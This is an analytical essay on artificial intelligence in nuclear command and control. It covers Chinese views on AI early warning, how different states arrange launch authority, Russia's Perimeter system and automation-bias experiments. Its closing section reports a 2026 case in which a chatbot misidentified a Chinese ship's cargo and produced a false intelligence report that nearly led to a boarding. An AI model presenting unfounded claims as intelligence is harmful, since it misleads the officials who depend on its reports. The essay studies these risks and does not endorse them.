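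That inference depends heavily on what China allows people to publish. An engineer can write about infrared noise without revealing how China would decide to launch, but a paper on which officers must agree before a launch would be far more sensitive. The lack of public proposals may mean that the military has no such rules or that it keeps them secret.

Chinese experts also disagree about whether AI would solve the problem. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports hopes that AI could screen incoming data, separate real warnings from false ones and give leaders more time. Saalman cites an academic at Dalian Maritime University who similarly argued in 2022 that more reliable early warning could reduce misjudgement. But the Jamestown article also reports fears that an enemy could deceive or poison the models, and that a shortage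 of good training data would make them unreliable. Richter and Tom cite the article as evidence of Chinese optimism about AI, but their account of Chinese opinion leaves out these fears.

Chinese journals are a weak guide to practice for other reasons as well. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, quote an article saying that AI could cross-check intelligence to identify nuclear attacks faster and more accurately. The article describes possible ways to combine AI and nuclear weapons, not equipment that China has installed. The Jamestown Foundation says such analysis has limited power to predict what China will do because the country is so secretive about its nuclear plans.

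Richter and Tom say they would change their minds if they saw evidence that fused data plays only a supporting role in decisions about nuclear use, or that each kind of sensor has its own software, so that officers receive two assessments. They would also take more discussion by China's leaders of false alarms as a sign that political safeguards were likely. They see few of these signs in Chinese military journals. But outsiders would have little chance of seeing the first two even if they existed, because they concern what happens inside a warning centre.

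## How do command structure and arsenal size change the risk?

Leaders who believe a false alarm still have to get an order to the people who hold the weapons, and those people have to be able to carry it out. States arrange this in very different ways, which affects how much harm an AI error could do and how much a government might gain by automating some of the steps.

### Always and never

Like the United States, every nuclear state wants its weapons always to work when the right person gives the order and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these aims the always/never problem. Requiring two people to act together illustrates the conflict. Suppose an officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching without a valid order and a 5 per cent chance of failing to launch with one. If two such officers must both act, and they behave independently, the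 chance of a wrongful launch falls to one in a million, but the chance that a valid order fails rises to nearly 10 per cent.

Feaver distinguished two broad approaches to nuclear command. Under assertive control, top leaders keep the ability to fire, and a unit that loses contact with them cannot launch. Under delegative control, leaders give officers that ability, so they can still fire if an attack destroys the capital. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compare all nine nuclear-armed states in *The Finger on the Button* and cite research based on Feaver's work in which states move between the two approaches. The choice depends on how quickly they would need to fire and on relations between civilian leaders and the military. Feaver based his account of new nuclear states largely on deduction because, as he explained in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992–93), reliable data on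 their systems were scarce.

The authority to order a launch is also different from the ability to carry one out. A president may have sole legal authority and still need other people at every step, while a crew may be able to fire without authority. Some states keep the two apart with permissive action links, locks that stop a warhead from arming until someone enters a code. British submarines have no such lock, and the Ministry of Defence has argued that they do not need one because so many people on board must act together. Software that checked codes, unlocked warheads or routed orders would affect the ability to launch, so a promise that only the prime minister can authorise a launch would not rule out such software.

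### Who can give the order

The table compares seven states. Except for North Korea's 2022 law, the details come from Lewis and Tertrais and describe the position in 2019.

| State | Who can order nuclear use | Who helps to carry it out | If the leader is cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president | Officers verify the order; four people turn keys to fire a land-based missile | The vice president and others succeed in a fixed order |
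| Russia | The president | The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff help to prepare the order | The prime minister succeeds; a system called Perimeter can relay a launch order |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister | Two officials verify the order; several officers on the submarine act together | Secret deputies; a letter on each submarine |
| China | The Central Military Commission, in practice probably Xi Jinping | Military staff send coded orders; missiles and warheads may have separate chains of command | No known procedure |
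| India | The prime minister, who chairs the Political Council | The national security adviser probably verifies the order | Alternative chains of command, with few public details |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs | Two people must act, and at some points three | The foreign minister takes the chair; an officer takes over only if six others cannot |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Unknown | An "automatic" strike under the 2022 law |

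The British letters are a form of pre-delegation. Each prime minister writes one to the commander of each of the four submarines, to be opened if the government has been destroyed. Past options included retaliating, holding fire and using the commander's own judgement. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, pre-delegation means authorising military action without knowing exactly when and how people will use the authority. A government that programmed a machine to retaliate would be doing much the same, but it could not expect the machine to exercise judgement as a naval officer would.

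Lewis and Tertrais suggest that every nuclear state might benefit from the kind of deliberation that India and Pakistan are supposed to hold. A council should be better than one leader at catching an AI's mistake, but only if its members have separate sources of information. If they all read the same machine-written summary, they may all make the same mistake.

Pakistan has since changed its system. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 made the army chief, Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) reports that this gives him full command over the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the nuclear stockpile. Each of the three armed services used to have its own nuclear command. According to a South Asian Voices analysis, a single army general now heads all three commands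 and reports to Munir. General Aamer Raza took up the post in 2026, according to The Quint's *Pakistan Military Restructure Puts Nuclear Command Under Tight Control*.

A commentary in Asia Times argues that civilians still hold authority over nuclear weapons. That could be true in law even if the army chief now controls nearly everything needed to carry out an order. According to the South Asian Voices analysis, the reform should lower the risk of accidental escalation because fewer divided bureaucracies will be involved in a crisis. The reform could also leave fewer independent offices to question a bad assessment, whether it came from an analyst or from AI.

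### How control loosens in a crisis

Feaver's two categories describe peacetime better than war. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, argues that every nuclear state eventually gives the people who hold its weapons the ability to fire them, but that states differ in when. The United States did so in peacetime during the Cold War, when its submarine crews could launch without a code from outside, and British crews still can. China seems to wait until very late, perhaps until after a nuclear attack. Narang hypothesizes that Pakistan and North Korea would do so early in a crisis.

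In peacetime, Pakistan controls its weapons tightly and stores warheads and missiles apart. If the Indian army mobilised, Pakistan would probably put warheads on its short-range Nasr missiles, which it built to use against invading troops, and prepare to move them towards the front. The crews would still need permission to fire, but little might physically stop them from firing without it. One reason for Pakistan to accept this danger is that India might cut its communications, and missiles that could not fire as a result would not deter an invasion. Narang acknowledges that commanders might hold the missiles back for longer, and that it is unclear which locks would remain on them.

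Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, concludes that arrangements like these make nuclear use more likely even if neither side crosses the other's declared red lines. Under them, an AI error can also do harm without any report of incoming missiles. If image-recognition software mistook an Indian exercise for mobilisation, Pakistan might send its Nasr batteries into the field. The chance of an unauthorised launch would then rise while leaders were still deciding what to believe. A similar mistake would change the risk much less on a British submarine, because its crew is able to fire even when there is no crisis.

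### Does American experience apply to new nuclear states?

In the 1990s, scholars argued over whether American and Soviet experience was a guide to what would happen in states with new arsenals. Much of that dispute applies equally to AI. Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan set out the two main positions in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, first published in 1995. Waltz argued that any government can see what nuclear retaliation would do to it, and so has "every incentive" to take good care of its weapons. The older nuclear states had kept control of crude early arsenals when their relations were at their worst, and he saw no reason newcomers should find it harder.

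Sagan answered that governments act through large organisations, which often fail to do what the national interest requires. Staff follow routines, units pursue their own goals, and people who expect blame for a mistake have a reason to hide it. Sagan also used Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and whose steps follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene.

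Much of Sagan's evidence came from the United States. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California. It then launched the tenth in a previously scheduled test, and no one considered how this might look to Moscow. In Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own, and someone altered the evidence before the investigators' findings reached higher authorities. On 28 October, NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had put a test tape into the system. In 1979, a simulated attack again appeared on NORAD's screens.

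Sagan considered the United States a hard test for the theory, because its military was highly professional and under firm civilian control. If such things happened there, they would probably be worse elsewhere. David Karl and Jordan Seng disagreed, saying that new nuclear states were not building smaller copies of the American system. In *Less is More* (1997), Seng argued that small arsenals are easier to command. A leader with few weapons can supervise them through a short chain of people and protect them by hiding them instead of preparing to fire quickly.

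Sagan's own theory partly supports Karl and Seng. If complexity and speed cause accidents, then accidents were especially likely in the United States, however good its officers were. Sagan even advised the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newest nuclear states, with very small forces, weapon components stored separately and civilians in charge of the warheads.

Arsenal size matters more for some accidents than for others. The United States has about 22 times as many usable warheads as Pakistan, so if every warhead had the same small chance of being in a fire or plane crash each year, it would have about 22 times as many such accidents. Pakistan could therefore handle each warhead much less safely and still have fewer of these accidents in total. The risk from a false warning or a mistaken order does not depend on the number of warheads in the same way, because either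 could lead a state to start a nuclear war whether it has 60 warheads or 3,700.

Part of Feaver's reply to the optimists was that a theory could correctly predict peace 99.5 per cent of the time and still be wrong in the other 0.5 per cent, which is not a trivial exception when the result is nuclear war (quoted in Knopf, 2002, *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*). His *Neooptimists and the enduring problem of nuclear proliferation* (1997) listed rival hypotheses for later research to test. The always/never problem also limits how far a small arsenal reduces the risk. A small arsenal is easier to destroy, so its owner may have to disperse it or give officers advance authority to use it in a crisis, and both loosen control.

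The record since then partly supports the optimists. Karl had compared the Chinese-Soviet border fighting of 1969 with crises between India and Pakistan, none of which had led to full-scale war. In 1999 India and Pakistan fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, and at least 1,000 people died, but neither side used nuclear weapons. Knopf accepts that the optimists' theory fits these outcomes better. He adds that both theories could be right, since leaders may usually act rationally and organisations may still sometimes fail them.

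An accident-free record is weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents. India and Pakistan have each gone 28 years since their 1998 tests without a known accidental nuclear explosion, or 56 years combined. If the true risk were 1 per cent a year in each state, there would still be a 57 per cent chance of no explosions in that time. Even a risk of 5 per cent a year would be just about compatible with the record.

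Khan (2020) recounts that after the 1998 tests, Pakistan set out its command system before any official doctrine because its policymakers considered the command system the greater responsibility. This is the kind of care that Waltz expected. But Narang thinks Pakistan may briefly have given its forces the ability to launch in peacetime, because it had no dedicated command network when the Kargil fighting began. In 2022, India accidentally fired a non-nuclear missile into Pakistan after the kind of procedural failure that Sagan described. The United States still has such failures too. In 2007, a bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that the warheads were real.

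Organisations in old and new nuclear states fail in similar ways. Small arsenals whose warheads are stored apart from their delivery systems are probably safer in peacetime, but that advantage could disappear quickly in a crisis.

### What the old arguments imply for AI

Sagan's argument, when applied to AI, is partly a warning that safeguards can create new risks. In the 1960s the Air Force worried that it might lose contact with its warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, and not know whether the cause was a broken line or a Soviet attack. It installed sensors to detect a nuclear explosion there and kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling overhead to watch the base. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the radar, the loss of contact might have looked like the start of a war. An AI monitor that checks other sensors could also produce false signals of its own, or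 could fail together with the equipment it checks.

Fear of blame could make this worse. An officer who nearly acts on a wrong output has little reason to report the near miss if superiors are likely to call it operator error, and engineers then never learn that the model failed. Officers in every military have ranks, careers and reputations to protect, so this could easily happen in any of the nine states.

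Waltz's argument suggests that governments will keep unreliable software away from launch decisions because they would suffer from a mistake. So far none has announced that it will let a machine decide. But that incentive helps only if people can see the danger. Leaders have little reason to doubt a model that has worked well through ten quiet years, even though nobody has seen how it behaves in a nuclear crisis.

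If Seng is right, a small nuclear state also has less use for AI in running its forces, because it does not have hundreds of launchers to coordinate or thousands of targets to rank. The states with the largest arsenals have more tasks for AI and more connections through which an error could spread. A small state could lose the advantage of its simpler system by adding AI it does not need, for prestige or because a rival has it.

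Feaver's framework suggests that peacetime tests may be a poor guide to how a model would perform in a crisis. If Pakistan tested a model in peacetime, the model would receive reports from a few guarded storage sites. In a crisis, it might have to track moving missile batteries from reports sent over damaged communication lines, and this kind of distribution shift makes machine learning unreliable. The problem should be worst in states whose forces change most between peace and war.

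### Which states have most reason to automate?

Michael Horowitz, who later helped to draft the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, argued in the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2018) that the more a state fears a first strike could destroy its arsenal, the more it gains from automation. An automated system can act quickly or when no human is available. Other things being equal, weaker states can therefore be expected to automate more than the United States, which is confident that it could retaliate.

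Leaders who distrust their officers could be more tempted to automate retaliation. A leader who fears an attack on the capital can authorize officers in advance to retaliate, but one who also fears a coup or an unauthorized launch may prefer to rely on a machine.

#### Russia's Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system in the 1980s so that its forces could retaliate even if an attack killed the leadership. According to Lewis and Tertrais, it can work only after someone has switched it on, nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian territory, and all contact with political and military leaders has ended. Officers can then send up rockets that broadcast the launch order.

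Lewis and Tertrais distinguish Russia's Perimeter system from the Dead Hand, a fully automatic system that the Soviet Union considered but never put into service. Scharre uses both names for the same system, which he calls semi-automated. In his account, if a set time passes without word from Moscow, the system sends launch codes to an officer in a bunker, who makes the final decision, though he notes that the evidence is contested. Both accounts keep a person in the loop, although people often call Perimeter the Dead Hand and describe it as fully automatic. That person may have only automated reports of what has happened outside. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that Perimeter was still on duty. No public evidence shows whether Russia has added AI to it.

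Scharre's explanation of Perimeter's purpose suggests that automation can sometimes reduce danger. Soviet leaders who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that their forces would retaliate if the attack proved real. Waiting would be less risky for them, so a false alarm would be less likely to cause a launch. But the system also created a new danger, because it might wrongly detect an attack. In 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of several hundred kilotons of TNT. A sensor might conceivably register such an event as a nuclear explosion, although Perimeter would also have to be switched on and have lost contact with Moscow.

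Perimeter fits the theory about distrust better than the one about weakness. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, and it worried about losing its leaders. Lewis and Tertrais describe a Soviet culture of strict control that allowed no pre-delegation apart from Perimeter. But the United States also had a technically similar system of rockets for broadcasting launch orders until 1991. A state can therefore automate the delivery of an order without being weak or unusually suspicious of its officers.

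#### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea seems to match both parts of the theory. It has a small arsenal, far stronger enemies and a leader with absolute power. In 2019 Lewis and Tertrais thought the country might have planned some automatic response in case an attack destroyed Pyongyang. A law of September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the nuclear command system.

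The law does not mention computers or AI. "Automatically" might refer to a machine, but it could equally mean that officers have standing orders to fire without waiting for Kim (pre-delegation). The wording could also be mainly a threat to deter the United States and South Korea from trying to kill him. Narang mentions rumours that North Korea once relied on its mobile phone network for nuclear command. A state with such poor communications would find it much easier to give officers sealed orders than to build a reliable automatic system.

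North Korea's law sets a looser trigger than Perimeter's, whether a person or a machine carries out the order. The law requires only that an attack has endangered the command system, so a conventional air strike could be enough. A communications failure during a crisis might look like the result of such a strike. If North Korea did use AI to judge whether its command was under attack, an error would be more dangerous than the same error in a system that also waited for nuclear explosions.

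#### An American proposal

In August 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new Russian and Chinese weapons, including hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles, might leave a president too little time to respond. They suggested an AI system, with responses chosen in advance, that would detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the forces.

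Luke O'Brien opposed the idea the following month in *Whither Skynet?* Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, also rejected it, although he strongly favoured AI elsewhere in the military. One serious objection is that an automatic system would turn a false warning into a launch, with nobody like Stanislav Petrov to doubt it. Another is that America has less need for such a system because its submarines could retaliate even if the president had no time to act. Lowther and McGiffin's best reply is that surviving submarines are of little use if nobody is left to give them an order. But that supports better communications or a clearer line of succession at least as much as it supports AI.

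The proposal came from the United States, the country Horowitz thought least likely to be tempted. The US government's actions fit his theory better, since in 2022 it promised to keep a human in the loop. The proposal's origin may reveal little, because American specialists can publish such ideas, while a Chinese or North Korean officer with the same idea would probably keep it inside the ministry.

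#### Where the theory fails

Pakistan is the clearest problem for the claim that weakness leads to automation. It fears that India could destroy or cut off its forces but, if Narang is right, it responds by letting soldiers fire the weapons early in a crisis. The military largely runs the nuclear programme, so it has less reason to prefer a machine to its own officers. Insecurity seems more likely to lead to automation when leaders also distrust the people who could fire the weapons.

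China shows that a state may not automate retaliation even when its arsenal is vulnerable and its political leaders control the weapons closely. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 but had no secure ability to retaliate until the early 1980s, according to Sagan, and the party kept close control of the weapons throughout. China hid missiles in caves, stored warheads separately and accepted that any response would be slow. It may have lacked the computers to automate retaliation, so this history is a poor guide to what it will do now. India also wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of the military's hands, and for years it did so by leaving the warheads with civilian agencies.

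These states found easier ways to deal with the same fears. Automation also has drawbacks that the theory leaves out. An automatic system needs sensors and communications that will survive an attack, and the states with most reason to want one often have the weakest of both. A dictator who distrusts his generals would have to trust the engineers instead. He would also give up some control, because a machine that can fire after his death might fire by mistake while he is alive.

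The theory is hard to test because so few cases are known. Americans learned of the Soviet Union's Perimeter system only after the Cold War, because the Soviets had kept it secret. Some of the states that appear to be exceptions could have secret systems too.

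## Do people trust machines in the same way in every nuclear state?

Most safeguards in nuclear command depend on somebody noticing that a machine is wrong. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a person who always agrees with the software won't catch its mistakes. Officers in different countries might trust the same software to different degrees, so a duty officer in one state could believe a false alarm that an officer in another would question.

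### How human oversight fails

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. People make an error of commission when they act on a machine's wrong advice, such as when an officer passes on a false alarm as real. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, such as when an officer ignores an odd radar echo because the software did not flag it.

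The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted its own mistaken judgement instead.

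American crews have also trusted machines too much. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries hit friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame these accidents partly on errors in how the system tracked and identified aircraft, and partly on an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. One country's armed forces have thus trusted machines both too much and too little, which is a reason to be wary of any claim about how "the Americans" or "the Russians" treat them.

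Better software can make automation bias worse. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Missile warning is an extreme case. Suppose a system gives one serious false alarm every ten years, and an officer serves for three years and is on duty a fifth of the time. That officer has about a 6 per cent chance of ever facing such an alarm. If the software interpreted the raw sensor data, officers would also get little practice doing so themselves, and might lack the skill to catch an error even if they suspected one.

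A government, like its officers, could trust machines too much. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) warns that a state that completely trusts its warning algorithms might employ fewer watch officers or none.

Time pressure adds to these problems because checking takes time, and it can also stop people from asking whether their equipment is working. Air Force Times (2025) describes a US Navy inquiry into a night in 2024 when American forces shot down one of their own jets. A data link had been down for about three hours, the enemy had responded faster than expected, and two returning jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that the link and the identification system were working. The account does not mention AI, but an officer could just as easily assume that a warning model was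 receiving all its data.

### Petrov and the alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker near Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty monitoring Soviet warning satellites. The computers indicated a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Relations with Washington were very tense because a few weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

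Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, he found it odd that the United States would attack with only five missiles. He did not entirely trust the new warning system, and ground radars had still not confirmed the launches several minutes later. Russia Matters adds that he had repeatedly been briefed to expect a massive attack. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Petrov also checked for visual confirmation of a launch before judging the alarm false.

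Accounts differ on whether Petrov passed the warning up the chain of command. RFE/RL says that he had orders to do so but did not. Podvig says that he reported to the higher command centre and told it the alarm was false. Podvig's version is more plausible, since the Soviet system may have sent the most serious alarms up automatically, with the officers' assessment to follow. If so, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, and his contribution was to tell them it was false.

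The fault lay with a satellite called Cosmos 1382. According to an encyclopedia article reproduced on doc.surf, sunlight on high clouds had lined up with the satellites' orbits in a rare way, and engineers later corrected for this by checking the readings against another satellite in a different orbit.

Petrov was right, but some of his reasons would not be reliable in another case. The small number of missiles was good evidence of a false alarm only if the Americans would not begin with a small strike, for example against Soviet command posts. The radars could not detect missiles below the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection meant little at first and more as the minutes passed. His doubts about a new system were sensible in 1983, but an officer who had worked with the same system for ten years without incident would probably not have shared them. And if software had combined the satellite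 and radar data into a single assessment, he might not have known that the radars had detected nothing.

Many people say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, and Horowitz argues that one "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure suggests that a war would have required many more mistakes. Other command centres might have had to evaluate the alarm before the General Staff acted on it. The General Staff's duty officer would then have set up a conference call, probably with the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could have issued a preliminary command, which would not have fired anything but would have allowed a launch order to reach the missiles. Normally the General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

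Podvig writes that there are almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Soviet planners had rejected launch on warning as their main option, but the system could technically have supported it. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has explicitly mentioned using nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data on a missile launch. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably not changed, but under this doctrine a false alarm could be more dangerous in Russia today than it was in 1983.

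The case proves that an officer in a strict military hierarchy could contradict a computer, even one whose designers took pride in leaving the assessment to machines. But we can infer very little from it about how many Soviet officers would have done the same, because it is compatible with almost any level of trust in machines among them. If only one officer in twenty would have doubted the alarm, there was still a 5 per cent chance that such an officer would be on duty.

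Petrov's case is also a poor comparison with the United States. American officers rejected false alarms in 1979 and 1980 too, but they had working sensors that contradicted the alarms and, in 1980, screens that showed nonsense. Petrov had much less evidence that his alarm was false. A fair comparison would require giving people in several countries the same evidence and advice.

### The nine-country experiment

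Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment of this kind with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and either ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, which they could accept by changing their answer.

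The researchers varied the advice at random. It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice could be right or wrong. In a few rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

Overall, participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after advice. When the advice came from an AI, how often they did so depended partly on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity (whether people had heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming, and use of applications they recognised as AI). The table gives the estimated chance that someone would change their answer after advice from the AI.

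| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Reliance on AI also depended on people's confidence in their own ability. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

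These figures measure reliance on AI, which is not always a mistake. Someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice has used the AI well. The estimates for people with the most background are also less certain than they appear in the table, because few participants were near the top of the scale. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

If the pattern is real, a short course on AI could do harm. Rautenbach wants states to train operators in healthy scepticism, but a brief introduction might move officers from the cautious end of the curve to its peak. The experiment does not prove this, because it compared different people at one moment and trained nobody.

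The 2023 paper does not report separate results for each country. Its statistical model allowed the average rate at which people changed their answers to vary by country, so that national differences would not distort the effect of AI background. But it used a single curve for that effect across all nine countries. This would hide the difference if, for example, Russians with some knowledge of AI relied on it most while French people with the same knowledge relied on it least. The data could probably show whether countries differ, because with 1,000 people in each, a gap of about four percentage points between two countries' average rates should be distinguishable from chance.

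Horowitz and Kahn point out that other international surveys have found large cultural differences in attitudes to AI. They cite one, the Moral Machine, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. Its results are a reason to look for national differences in trust, but people who disagree about which lives to save can still be equally ready to believe a machine's warning.

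The experiment did not include four of the nine nuclear-armed states: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. It would be especially useful to know how Indian and Pakistani officers respond to advice under pressure, because they would have very little time to check a warning.

### Would officers behave like civilians?

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or under and had attended university.

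In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets changed to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The researchers estimated that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI. Civilians therefore seem to be a poor guide to how often officers make this mistake, at least in the United States.

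Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. Giving weight to testing is sensible when identifying aircraft, but it could mislead in missile warning because the tests would use only simulated attacks.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians were equally likely to reject good advice, doing so in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their totals, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, are about what one would expect if they had counted all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good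 advice. The result on wrong advice is less vulnerable to this problem because the cadets were better at the task, so wrong advice would have contradicted them more often and given them more chances to be misled.

The comparison also does not separate the effects of military training, nationality and date. The cadets attended an American academy and took part in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released. The cadets also knew much more about AI. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for AI background but not for country. Some of the gap could therefore reflect differences between Americans and other people, or between 2022 and 2025, rather than between soldiers and civilians.

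Findings about cadets may not apply to launch officers, even if the study were perfect. Cadets in the survey see ten aircraft in a few minutes and lose nothing by misidentifying one, while a warning officer may wait years for one serious alarm. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because the adviser either gave an opinion or was out of reach, and never wrongly stayed silent. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating it with older officers and other branches of the military. Repeating it at military academies in China, India or France would be more useful for comparing nuclear states.

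Other research on soldiers that they cite also comes from the United States. Surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that members of the American military can trust AI in principle and still be cautious about how to use and oversee it. Officers elsewhere may commonly share these attitudes, but surveys of Americans cannot establish that.

### Rank and blame

Culture is only one possible reason for national differences. An officer's willingness to contradict a machine also depends on what happens to officers who are wrong. Let *q* be the officer's estimate of the chance that an alarm is real. Let *X* be the penalty for dismissing a real attack and *Y* the penalty for passing on a false alarm as real. An officer who cared only about avoiding punishment would call the alarm false when

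*q* < *Y* / (*X* + *Y*).

If the penalties for dismissing a real attack and for accepting a false alarm are equal, the officer will contradict the machine whenever the alarm is more likely to be false than true. If the penalty for dismissing a real attack is nine times as heavy, the officer must be more than 90 per cent sure that the alarm is false. Two officers with the same training, evidence and opinion of the software could therefore act differently because they serve under different rules. Officers also care about things other than punishment, including whether they start a nuclear war, so real decisions would be less mechanical.

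A state could unintentionally increase the penalty for disagreeing with a machine. Superiors can blame an approved system for an error if the officer followed it, but they will blame an officer who wrongly overruled it. Sagan's account of people in American missile units hiding mistakes to protect themselves suggests that democracies have this problem too. It may be worse where leaders suspect their officers of disloyalty, because withholding a warning could look like sabotage. This is a reasonable guess about Russia, China or North Korea, but Petrov's case does not support it especially well, since his superiors questioned him intensely but at first praised his decision.

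Strict obedience could make people less likely to defer to a machine. A junior officer who must report every alarm and leave the decision to a superior does not have to decide whether to trust the software. Suppose three offices examine a false alarm in turn, and each has a 50 per cent chance of recognising that it is false. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one will recognise it is 87.5 per cent. If the senior offices accept the first one's judgement, the chance falls to 50 per cent. The Soviet system had several such layers, but outsiders do not know how independently they worked.

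The *PLA Daily* article against automated retaliation and the Russian experts' expectation that human judgement will remain central show that people in both countries know about the problem. But these are opinions about policy, and they do not establish how a Chinese lieutenant would respond to a screen showing incoming missiles if the commander had praised the software the week before.

Differences between states may also be temporary. Horowitz argues that people tend to expect too much of a new technology, then lose faith in it, sometimes after it has improved enough to deserve more trust. Eventually their expectations may match how well it works. If he is right, officers in a state that has just installed a warning model might trust it too much, while officers in a state that has had a bad experience with a similar model might trust theirs too little. Researchers who surveyed both groups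 could easily mistake this for a difference in national culture. Horowitz also expects psychology and the way organisations behave to shape nuclear risk more than the technology itself does, which would make it harder to apply findings about one state's officers to another's.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed in September that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it. Their CNN article relied on four people familiar with the episode.

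Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

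The analyst's acceptance of the chatbot's answer looks like automation bias. But the people who read the report may not have known that it used AI, because it apparently looked like any other intelligence report. Participants in the aircraft experiments, by contrast, always knew whether their advice came from an AI. Training officers to be sceptical of AI would not have helped readers who thought they were relying on a human analyst. They would have needed a label showing which parts came from AI, and a way to trace each claim to its source.

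The evidence is second-hand and anonymous. One source's claim that the episode "almost started a war" is an opinion, and boarding a cargo ship is far less serious than using nuclear weapons. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions. The account does not connect the chatbot to nuclear command, but the error is the kind Shanahan warned about, in which AI used elsewhere in the military affects what a nuclear commander believes.

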